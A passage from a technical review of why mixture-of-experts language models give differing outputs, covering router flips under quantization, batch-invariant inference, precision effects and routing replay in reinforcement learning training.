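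These averages combine much larger effects in opposite directions. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, changed routes raised the loss on some tokens, which added 0.204 to the average, and lowered it on others, which subtracted 0.182. The net increase was 0.022, about a tenth of what the harmed tokens alone added. In OLMoE, only 57% of the flips in the layer that Gu scored coincided with a higher loss.

The margin predicts fairly well which routing decisions flip, but not which flips do harm. Given one decision that flipped and one that did not, comparing their margins identified the flipped one 77% of the time. Given a harmful flip and a harmless one, the same comparison identified the harmful one 49% of the time, no better than chance. A server that restored the original expert wherever the margin was small would therefore undo helpful flips along with harmful ones.

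The main results come from simulated quantization. When Gu used software that actually stores the cache in 4 bits, the estimated share was 0.19, but the interval included zero (−0.11 to 0.39). The share also depends on what is quantized. For the experts' weights, Gu found a lower bound of about 0.12.

### Freezing the routes of compressed models

Felicio studied how often compressing a model changes its next-token choices. The main part of the study covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 dense models. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same fixed text and checked at every position whether both ranked the same token first. Because the text was fixed, a different choice at one position could not change the input at later positions.

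Felicio later extended the study to OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, running both models on school mathematics, general-knowledge questions and encyclopedia passages, and OLMoE on program code as well. Felicio left the routers uncompressed in bf16, as quantization software for such models usually does, so routes changed only because the routers' input vectors changed.

To isolate the effect of routing, Felicio tested each compressed copy twice, once with its own routes and once with the scores in every router replaced by those of the uncompressed model, which restored both the original experts and their original weights. The difference in the number of changed tokens between the two passes is the part of the change due to routing. Felicio tested nine kinds of compression or noise on each of nine combinations of model and text, using 64 sequences per combination, for a total of 81 comparisons.

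With 4-bit compression, the router picked a different set of experts in 40–57% of all routing decisions, but these changes accounted for only 7–15% of the changed tokens. Most of the changed tokens would have changed even with the original routes. With 8-bit compression, routing changes accounted for 48–66% of the changed tokens.

Routing can account for a larger share of the changed tokens at 8 bits without changing more tokens. If 8-bit compression changes 1% of a model's next tokens and 4-bit compression changes 10%, roughly as Felicio's results for dense models imply, routing would account for changes in about 0.5–0.7% of all tokens at 8 bits and 0.7–1.5% at 4 bits. The direct damage would fall from about 9% of tokens at 4 bits to less than 1% at 8 bits. This is likely because higher precision reduces the direct error everywhere, while a route flip, though rarer, still swaps a whole expert.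 Felicio suggests that exact ties in the bf16 routers may also explain part of routing's share at 8 bits.

Restoring the original scores also restores the weights of experts that both versions chose, so the shares include more than the effect of route flips. Felicio ran this extension after the main study, on only two models and without registering predictions for it. Larger sparse models and quantized routers remain untested.

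### The same relation in dense and sparse models

Felicio's main finding relates changed tokens to total variation, a measure of how far a set of probabilities has shifted. If p(v) is the original probability of token v and q(v) its probability after compression, then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and compression changes these to 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05. The top token has changed, and the total variation is half of 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.04. As with the margin condition, there is a guarantee: the top token cannot change if the total variation is less than half the gap between the two highest original probabilities, which here is 0.05 / 2 = 0.025.

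This guarantee allows many more changes than Felicio observed. The fraction of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 across the 802 dense copies. For example, when the average total variation was 0.04, about 4% of top tokens changed. The fraction also grew roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (an exponent of 0.5). The table compares the ranges for dense and sparse models. Each value in a range summarizes one model on one kind of text.

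| Relation | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tokens divided by total variation, main texts | 0.76–1.29 | 1.03–1.21 |
| The same ratio on program code | 0.98–1.05 | 0.99 |
| Exponent relating changed tokens to KL divergence, main texts | 0.46–0.58 | 0.49–0.52 |

The sparse models fall within the dense range in all three rows. Dense models differ more from each other, since one that Felicio tested later had a ratio of 0.91 on code. Freezing the routes changed the ratio by a median of 1.5%, and by less than 10% in 73 of the 81 comparisons. So for a given shift in probabilities, a sparse model changes about as many tokens as a dense one, whether or not its routes are frozen.

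Felicio's explanation for the ratio may account for this. Most kinds of compression change next-token scores much as random noise would, and the ratio then depends mainly on how the uncompressed model spreads its probabilities. A route flip causes an abrupt change inside one layer, but its effect mixes with many other small errors before reaching the output.

The relation does not show whether sparse models are more fragile. The same compression could shift a sparse model's probabilities more than a dense model's, and so change more tokens, while the ratio stayed the same. Testing this would require a dense and a sparse model matched in size and training, which Felicio did not have.

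### From a route flip to a different answer

These results allow a rough estimate of how often a route flip changes the output. OLMoE has 16 layers, so if 40–57% of routing decisions change at 4 bits, each token's expert set changes in about six to nine layers, which makes about 640 to 910 route flips per 100 tokens. If compression changes 10 of those 100 tokens, routing accounts for 0.7 to 1.5 of them. On these assumptions, one output token changes for every 400 to 1,300 route flips. A single flip therefore almost never changes the next token, but a long answer contains thousands of flips.

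A changed token is also not necessarily wrong. Felicio removed weights from a dense model, Gemma-3-4B, in two ways. Both changed nearly the same fraction of tokens on school mathematics, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

The 8-bit result is more relevant to live servers, where the errors come from rounding and are even smaller. It suggests that routing accounts for a larger share of the changes as the errors shrink. But compression is still a poor model of a server because it alters the numbers in the same way every time, so a compressed model can differ from the original and still give identical answers to identical requests. Answers to identical requests vary only if the errors vary, and none of these experiments measured how much rounding errors vary under real traffic.

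Testing on a fixed text also hides how changes build up, because during generation two runs continue from different text after their first difference. When Felicio ran the same uncompressed dense model with two different low-level routines, the top token differed at about two of 1,024 positions (0.2%). If each token differed independently at that rate, only about 14% of 1,000-token answers would be identical under greedy decoding. The differences tend to cluster, which would leave more answers unchanged.

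## Repeated identical requests to running models

Users noticed early on that hosted models could answer the same prompt differently at temperature zero. According to *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, a user asked about this behavior in Codex, OpenAI's programming model, in 2021. When someone later asked OpenAI's technical staff about it at a developer round table, they said they were confused too and suspected bugs or some nondeterminism in optimized floating-point arithmetic.

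### The conjecture about GPT-4

In August 2023, the developer Sherman Chann argued that GPT-4's answers to identical requests vary because it is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, an argument summarized in Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023). Chann drew on Puigcerver and colleagues' description of tokens competing for places in an expert. If a request is batched with different tokens each time, one of its tokens might get a place in an expert on one run but not on the next. As evidence, Chann reported that GPT-4's answers varied substantially more than those of other OpenAI models, with the possible exception of some GPT-3.5 models.

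This is weak evidence because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so both the sparsity and the capacity limit were assumptions. GPT-4 also differed from the older models in size, training and probably serving software, and any of these could change how often two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Chann speculated that GPT-3.5-turbo might be sparse as well, but variation is evidence of sparsity only if dense models give stable answers, and the 2021 complaint concerned Codex, which OpenAI had built from the dense GPT-3.

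In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, using settings meant to be deterministic, and found differences in accuracy of up to 15%. More tests of hosted models would not have settled what caused these differences, because customers can't see the batches or the software that produced them.

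### How the size of a batch changes a sum

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which explains why identical requests can get different answers. Its explanation does not involve experts. The paper first rejects the popular account that a chip adds its cores' results in whatever unpredictable order they arrive. Some software does this, but the routines that run a language model generally don't. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave bit-identical results every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore produce the same answers.

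The set of requests processed together changes from run to run. If the imaginary three-digit machine from earlier adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the result can depend on the batch size. In a large batch, every core has its own request, so one core adds all four numbers in turn. Each 0.4 is lost to rounding, and the result is 100. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits the sum between two of them. The first adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100, the second adds 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Both results are repeatable for a given batch size, but users can't control how busy the server is, so to them the answer seems to change at random.

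Batch invariance requires the order of additions for each token to stay the same whatever the batch size. Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers, and each needs its own remedy:

- **Normalization** rescales each token's vector, which requires a sum over its entries. One core can always do the whole sum, even when others are idle.
- **Matrix multiplication** normally switches between several routines according to the size of the matrices. Using a single routine for all sizes made it about 20% slower than the chip maker's standard library.
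- **Attention** adds up contributions from all earlier tokens. With 1,000 of them, a server might use four pieces of 250 when many cores are free and two of 500 when few are. The remedy is to fix the size of a piece, so that there are always three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

Attention adds a further complication because a server may process a prompt in several parts and store intermediate results, which can change how the sums are grouped. Suppose the server works in blocks of 32 tokens, has stored results for 80 tokens and is processing 48 more. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second, but if it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs only four. Adding the new tokens' intermediate results to the store before computing attention removes the difference.

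This account applies to both dense and sparse models. A sparse model's router and experts consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so the same remedies apply to them. If the router's scores are bit-identical across repeated requests, the router chooses the same experts, provided the software breaks exact ties by a fixed rule.

In a dense feed-forward block, the size of the multiplication depends only on how many tokens are in the batch. The size of an expert's multiplication also depends on where the router sends other users' tokens, so it can change even when the number of tokens in the batch doesn't. When the size changes, some software may add the numbers in a different order.

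### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on a sparse model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, let each answer run to 1,000 tokens, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched at most about 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City", which is also correct. Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from later differences among the other 992.

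With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. A large sparse model can therefore be completely repeatable, which Chann's conjecture would not predict. If tokens had been competing for places in the experts, removing the rounding differences would probably not have been enough to make the answers identical.

The experiment can't show how many of the 80 texts began with a route flip, because batch-invariant routines stabilize both the router's scores and the scores of the candidate tokens. The variation would disappear whichever of the two had caused it. Thinking Machines Lab also used only one prompt and did not repeat the test on a dense model.

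Dense models vary too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of the dense Qwen3-8B on SGLang, an open-source serving engine. Over 50 trials with varying batch sizes, one prompt produced three or four different texts, depending on which attention routine the server used. In a harder test, which mixed prompts cut from the same long document, one setting produced 18 different texts. Turning on batch-invariant routines reduced every count to one.

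In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined how such differences grow. They sent 350 requests to the dense Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent the same requests at six per second so that the server had to batch them. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But once one token differed, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. Because a single early split can make two answers look unrelated, the number of distinct texts is a poor measure of how often rounding changes a token.

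### Dense and sparse models under changing batches

A direct comparison has to vary batch size in the same way for both kinds of model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, did this with one fixed prompt and greedy decoding. Each model answered the prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and as one of 128 mixed requests. Across these five conditions, a model could produce between one and five different texts.

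The difference between the dense and sparse models shrank when Verma repeated the test five times and added two more models. The first run had looked like good evidence for an effect of sparsity, because the dense Qwen3-8B produced two different texts, which diverged at token 58, while the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four, with the earliest divergence at token 13.

| Model | Type | Distinct texts, first run | Distinct texts, repeated runs |
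|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | – | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sparse | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sparse | – | 3.8 on average (3 to 4) |

Verma concludes that the sparse models were at least as sensitive to the batch as the dense ones. The repeated runs support little more than that. The sparse Qwen model tied with the larger dense one, so the only evidence of greater sensitivity comes from gpt-oss-20b, which is from a different developer. The models also differ in size, training and the routines that run them, and Verma says they are not a matched comparison.

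The counts also depend heavily on the prompt and the setup. Qwen3-8B produced one distinct text in Verma's repeated runs but three or four in LMSYS's simplest test. A larger batch is not necessarily more likely to change the output. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B's answer changed at batch size 8 but not at 32 or 128.

Verma did not record which experts the routers chose, the routers' margins or how many tokens each expert received. Route flips at near-ties are a plausible reason for gpt-oss-20b's higher count of distinct texts, especially since Felicio found that routing accounted for a larger share of changed tokens when the numerical errors were smaller. To test this, one could run the prompt alone, record its routes, force the model to use them in all the other batches, and see whether the number of distinct texts falls. If it stayed at three or four, routing would not be the main cause.

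### Changed wording and changed correctness

Two different texts can both be right, like the two versions of Feynman's birthplace. To find out how often a change in wording also changes the result, Verma compared answers to the same questions with prefix caching on and off. Prefix caching stores the attention data for text that many prompts share, such as a long instruction, so that the server doesn't have to recompute it. In principle this should not change the answer, but it does change how the server performs the calculation.

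Verma tested three models without routed experts on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions. The last two columns below show the percentage of all questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when caching was on.

| Model | Texts changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.1 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
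| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | +0.9 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 0.0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The changes in accuracy are no larger than the variation between sets of questions. For Qwen3-8B, caching altered the text of nearly half the answers, but only about one in 16 of those altered answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Llama-3.1-8B, about one in nine did. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average doesn't show how many individual answers became wrong.

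Other software settings have effects of similar size. When Verma switched Qwen3-8B from one widely used attention routine to another, 55% of its answers changed. Repeating the run with the same routine changed fewer than 1%. Anyone who compares a dense model on one setup with a sparse model on another could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of routing.

Rounding differences can affect accuracy more on hard problems with long answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four dense models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They used both bf16 and fp32, a 32-bit format with 16 more binary digits of precision. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The first two models write long chains of reasoning before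 they answer.

| Model | AIME 2024, bf16 | AIME 2024, fp32 | MATH-500, bf16 | MATH-500, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30. If rounding changed the result of each problem independently, the standard deviation would be about four times smaller on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, because √(500/30) is about 4. The actual ratios range from 2 to 9, so AIME's small number of problems probably explains much of the gap between the two tests.

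Wording was far less stable than accuracy here as well. With bf16, more than 90% of the first model's MATH-500 answers diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations, compared with 2.2% with fp32. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Such near-ties were common in the reasoning models, and their long answers contain many of them.

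Averaging over several randomly sampled answers reduces the problem. The standard deviation of the first model's AIME score in bf16 was 1.7 points with 16 sampled runs per configuration and 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs, fp32 no longer had an advantage, as its standard deviation was 0.7, so the remaining variation was probably mostly due to random sampling.

All of these models are dense, so their results set a baseline that a sparse model would have to exceed before anyone could attribute the difference to routing. Finding out whether one does would require running the same paired tests on a sparse model and recording its routes.

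### The cost of identical answers

Serving engines now offer batch invariance for some sparse models. In September 2025, LMSYS supported it in SGLang only for dense models and listed sparse ones as future work. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes Qwen3-30B-A3B among its example configurations. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar feature, still in beta, and lists the models on which its developers have verified it. The sparse ones include DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen3-30B-A3B and both sizes of gpt-oss. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 are not listed, although the developers note that other models may also work.

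Operators have to turn on batch-invariant execution, which can slow the server down. The vLLM project warns of a slowdown but gives no figure. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on the dense Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the lab's first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention routine. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34% on the same model with its two faster attention routines. These figures may not carry over to sparse models, whose running time is divided differently among operations.

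DeepSeek's experience suggests that the slowdown depends mostly on how much work goes into the routines. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's batch-invariant routines add minimal overhead. For attention during generation, DeepSeek wrote two routines that divide the work differently but add up the numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing a single bit of the result. DeepSeek designed these routines for a particular model, and developers of a general-purpose engine can't easily do the same for every model it supports.

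Gond and colleagues object to slowing every user's requests when only some need repeatable answers. In one of their tests, a server handled 11 requests at a total of 931 tokens per second. When just one of them needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the total fell to 415. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed and then checks them in groups, using a calculation of fixed size that always adds numbers in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check.

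Higher precision can also make differences rare, but it doesn't rule them out. Yuan and colleagues found that fp32 doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16. They therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 only for the calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full fp32. With this method, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Higher precision should also make rounding errors less likely to change which expert a router picks, but Yuan and colleagues did not test any sparse models.

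A batch-invariant model can still produce different results on different types of chip, because the chips may perform the same multiplication in a different internal order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that produces identical bits on different graphics chips by using only one standardized operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third with a single rounding.

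Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, avoids the problem by converting the weights to whole numbers and doing all the calculations in whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so neither the batch nor the hardware can affect the sum. The router's scores are whole numbers too, and a fixed rule based on the experts' position in the list breaks ties. Karim ran the 107-billion-parameter sparse model GLM-4.5-Air across three machines and got exactly the same bits as on a single machine. Karim does not claim any gain in speed.

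Running a model in whole-number arithmetic doesn't guarantee the answer that the original floating-point model would have given. For a small dense model, the two versions had the same top token at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. The whole-number version will pick the same token every time at each of those three positions, whether or not it is the better choice.

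## Training runs that diverge because tokens change experts

During training, a rounding difference can change a model's weights, whereas in a finished model it can change only an answer. If it sends a token to expert 7 instead of expert 8, the token updates expert 7 rather than expert 8, and every later step starts from slightly different weights. To measure how far such runs diverge, Xin trained small language models 80 times, changing one thing at a time.

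### The same recipe on different numbers of processors

Developers mainly split training between processors by giving each one part of the batch or some of the experts. Xin calls the combination of these two splits the layout. The layout often changes during a long run, for example when a machine fails or a cluster grows. In exact arithmetic it would make no difference, but in practice it changes the order in which the processors add numbers.

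Xin's basic sparse model has 25 million parameters, of which 10 million are active, and uses 4 of 16 experts per layer. It trained on 20 million tokens of web text in 1,221 steps. Xin used nine layouts and kept the data order and the seed (the number that determines the random starting weights) fixed. Two runs with the same layout matched bit for bit, so any difference between runs with different layouts came from the layout.

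To judge the size of these differences, Xin also trained models with a new seed, with the data in a new order, and with one starting weight changed by the smallest amount the number format allows. The table compares each model's next-token probabilities with those of the reference run on 16,384 tokens of unseen text. All these runs used fp32. The dense model has the same number of active parameters as the sparse one.

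| Change | KL divergence at the end | Relative to a new seed | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, new seed | 0.350 | 1.00 | 66.4% |
| Sparse, new data order | 0.512 | 1.46 | 59.0% |
| Sparse, new layout | 0.280 | 0.80 | 68.9% |
| Sparse, one weight nudged | 0.283 | 0.81 | 68.5% |
| Dense, new seed | 0.365 | 1.00 | 65.9% |
| Dense, new layout | 0.043 | 0.12 | 86.2% |
| Dense, one weight nudged | 0.048 | 0.13 | 85.9% |

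In the sparse model, the difference between layouts grew from about 4 × 10⁻⁹ at step 8 to 0.02 at step 64. The runs with the eight alternative layouts, the nudges and a different number of processor threads all ended at nearly the same distance from the reference.

Quality did not change, with final losses between 4.576 and 4.610 for the nine layouts and between 4.582 and 4.626 for the models with new seeds. The models from different layouts were also more alike than their predictions suggest. The loss rose by about 0.42 along a straight line between the weights of two such models, compared with 3.5 for models with different seeds.

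Changing the layout can also change a training rule, because many systems compute the balancing penalty or the capacity limit separately on each processor. This affects which tokens an expert drops. Switching to per-processor rules made the early difference between runs about 400 times larger than changing the layout alone did, but the final difference was the same.

The dense model's advantage depends on precision. In fp16, a 16-bit format, its difference between layouts rose to 0.58 times the difference from a new seed, while the sparse model's stayed at 0.81 times. The sparse model still diverged sooner, passing a KL divergence of 0.01 by step 64, compared with step 128 for the dense model. The bf16 format, common in large training runs, has three fewer bits of precision than fp16, so a dense model might drift further in bf16, which would narrow the gap, but Xin did not test this.

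### Near-ties and the number of experts

Xin attributes the sparse model's divergence to near-ties in the router. At step 8, decisions that had flipped between two runs had smaller margins than decisions that had not in at least 97% of pairwise comparisons. By step 16, a new layout had flipped fewer than 0.1% of decisions in fp32, and the 10% of decisions with the smallest margins flipped 65 to 130 times as often as the rest. From step 128 on, most decisions differed and the margin predicted little, because the weights themselves had diverged.

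These figures show where the first flips occur, but they can't show that flips drive the runs apart, because any tiny disturbance would flip near-ties first, as the margin condition implies. The dense model is better evidence, because it has no router and stayed close to its reference in fp32. Xin did not run a direct test, which would make one run reuse another's recorded routes and check whether the two still diverged.

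Xin then switched to fp16 and varied the number of experts while keeping total and active size fixed. Here a near-tie is a margin below 1% of the spread of the token's scores.

| Experts | Used per token | Near-ties early in training | Expert sets changed at the end | Output difference relative to a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.7% | 68% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 6.6% | 94% | 0.81 |
| 32 | 8 | 11.9% | 100% | 0.85 |
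| 64 | 16 | 23.3% | 100% | 0.81 |

Near-ties roughly doubled with each doubling of the experts, yet the outputs drifted no further. Xin concludes that many small experts are largely interchangeable but their assignments are almost impossible to reproduce. Much of the rise in changed sets comes from their size, though, since a set of 16 experts has more chances to differ than a set of two. If, in every model, each chosen expert had a 43% chance of being replaced, 68% of sets would change with two experts per token, 89% with four and 99% with eight.

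More near-ties did not make the runs diverge sooner either. At step 32, the difference between layouts was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ with 8 experts but only 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ with 64, close to the dense model's 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, possibly because each of 16 chosen experts contributes little to the output. However, Xin trained only one model with a changed layout for each number of experts, so the ranking at a single early step may be due to chance.

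The timing of a disturbance mattered more. When Xin changed the layout at step 128, the final difference was about 35% of the difference a new seed causes. For a change at step 1,024, it was only 2%. The late change had just 197 steps left to grow, but that does not explain the whole gap, because runs with different layouts from the start were about ten times further apart by step 128 than runs ever became after the late change.

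These results all come from very small models. The difference was similar at the three sizes Xin tested (0.81, 0.88 and 0.86 times the difference caused by a new seed), but the largest model had 117 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 14,000 times larger. At a loss of 4.6, the model also typically gives the correct next token a probability of only about 1%. Small changes easily alter the top choice of a model that unsure, so a well-trained model might change fewer tokens. Xin also kept the learning rate constant after the first 100 steps and did not study later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

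### Two engines for one model

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less probable. Most systems use an inference engine, such as SGLang or vLLM, to generate the answers quickly. A separate training engine, such as Megatron, then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model to compute the weight updates.

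The two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they hold the same weights, because they order their additions differently and may use different precision. The training method, however, assumes that the model it is adjusting wrote the answers. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the discrepancy as a ratio for each token:

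$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here y_t is the token, h_t is the text before it, and the two probabilities come from the training and inference engines. If the inference engine gave the token a probability of 0.4 and the training engine gives it 0.2, the ratio is 0.5.

In a sparse model, the generation and training engines can also choose different experts for the same token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report by the company RadixArk on its training system, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 during generation and to experts 2 and 8 during training. The update then changes expert 8, which did not help produce the token, and skips expert 7, which did.

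Weight updates, like rounding, can cause such differences. Systems often divide a batch of answers among several updates, so the weights have changed by the time the later answers are used. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that the choice of experts depends on both the engine and the age of the weights, which makes the method's usual approximation more likely to fail.

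In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch between training and inference in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model answered 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, the inference engine, and Megatron, the training engine, then processed the same text with the same weights. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 1.5 × 10⁻³, compared with 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the dense Qwen3-8B.

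### Replaying the recorded experts

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, makes the training engine use the experts that the inference engine chose:

1. While generating an answer, the inference engine records which k experts it used for each token in each layer. It does not record their scores or weights.
2. The training engine processes the same text and computes its own router scores, but it uses the recorded experts instead of picking its own top k.
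3. It calculates each recorded expert's weight in the sum as usual, from its own scores.
4. It combines the outputs of those experts and works out how to change the model. The gradients, which determine these changes, reach the recorded experts and, through their weights in the sum, the router. Other experts get no gradient from this token in this layer.

In the worked example from the start, experts 3 and 6 had scores of 2.0 and 1.6. Suppose expert 1 scores 1.599 in the inference engine but 1.601 in the training engine. Without replay, the training engine would use experts 3 and 1, and the layer's output would be (0.2, −0.4) instead of (1.8, −1.0). With replay, it uses experts 3 and 6, and the output is again (1.8, −1.0). In a real model the match is less exact because, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out, the token vectors, router scores and expert weights can still differ between engines.

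Replay roughly halved the KL divergence in Qwen3-30B-A3B, to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to that of the dense model. This is stronger evidence about routing than the comparison with Qwen3-8B, because replay changed only the choice of experts. The result also fits Felicio's finding that routing accounted for about half or more of the changed tokens when numerical errors were small.

Ma and colleagues then trained the model for up to 180 steps. The table shows its highest average score at any step on four mathematics benchmarks, with the step at which training collapsed in brackets. The uncorrected runs used GRPO, a common method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same problem. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's influence by the ratio k_t, capped at 2. GSPO compares probabilities for whole answers instead of single tokens.

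| Starting model | Updates per batch | No correction | Other correction | Replay | Replay plus the other correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 48.8 (120) | GSPO: 66.8 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 62.2 (60) | TIS: 66.2 (105) | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Base | 1 | 61.7 (105) | TIS: 69.2 | 70.7 | 69.2 |

Uncorrected training also collapsed on a software engineering task and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a different sparse model. Replay prevented collapse in all five settings. The mismatch grew before the collapses. In the run that failed at step 60, the engines' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%.

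The evidence that replay beats other corrections is weaker. GSPO also prevented collapse, as did TIS in one of two settings, and replay led by only 1.3 to 1.5 points in those cases. Each score comes from a single run. The larger gaps partly reflect lost training, because a run that collapses early has less time to reach a high score.

### Later results with replay

The Shopee LLM team used replay to train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a sparse model with hundreds of billions of parameters, as described in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025). The team found that the discrepancy between vLLM and Megatron became especially pronounced after the router. Replay reduced this discrepancy from the order of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. The team says this stabilized training, but its figures for replay measure the discrepancy, not the quality of the resulting model.

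Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Relax*, compared training with and without replay on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using two training systems. Replay reduced the mismatch by about 38% on both, yet all four runs followed the same reward curve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that replay does no harm, but these runs also improved equally well without it. Replay made each step 32% slower on the existing veRL system and 1.9% slower on their own system.

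Higher precision can also reduce mismatch. Zhang and colleagues switched the dense Qwen3-4B from bf16 to fp16 and reduced the average difference in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. However, the Shopee team found that fp16 calculations overflowed in extremely large models.

RadixArk makes replay optional in Miles and left it off when training the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. In that run, the inference engine kept writing new answers while the training engine worked through older ones. *Miles v0.1* suggests that replay may have little effect in such asynchronous training, because many other things also cause mismatch. It reports the run's speed over the first 30 measured steps. The collapses that Ma and colleagues saw came after 60 steps or more, so the speed figures provide little evidence about long-term stability.

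Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Router Drift Control* that replay can even hold training back. After updates change the router, it may select experts that the older version did not choose. Under replay, those experts receive no gradient, and the ones the older version chose are trained instead. The paper proves that this can bias the updates, but not that the bias is large enough to matter.

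Jin and colleagues' alternative compares how often the generation and training engines used each expert over a whole answer. It discards the 8% of answers with the largest differences and lets the training engine select its own experts for the rest. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with vLLM generating in an 8-bit format and Megatron training in bf16. The table shows the average of the best scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

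| Training | No correction | Replay | TIS | TIS plus discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch of 2,048 answers | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 16 updates per batch | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Asynchronous | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

Replay helped when answers were old but not when they were fresh. In asynchronous training, it prevented the collapse that uncorrected training suffered after about 100 steps, though accuracy declined late in the run. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Jin and colleagues combined that method with TIS but tested replay alone. *Stale but Stable*, which also studied asynchronous training, found the largest gain from combining replay with GSPO, but cautions that its experiments do not establish a unique cause.

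The age of the answers can't explain why the reports disagree. With one update per batch, Ma and colleagues still saw uncorrected training collapse, while Jin and colleagues found no benefit from replay. Both groups used the same architecture and learning rate, but Jin and colleagues started from the released, fully trained model and generated answers at lower precision. Replay reliably reduces mismatch and prevents some collapses, but nobody has isolated the conditions that make it necessary. Batch-invariant routines shared by both engines could eliminate the rounding differences, but not the mismatch from training on answers generated by an earlier version of the model.

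### Equally good models that disagree

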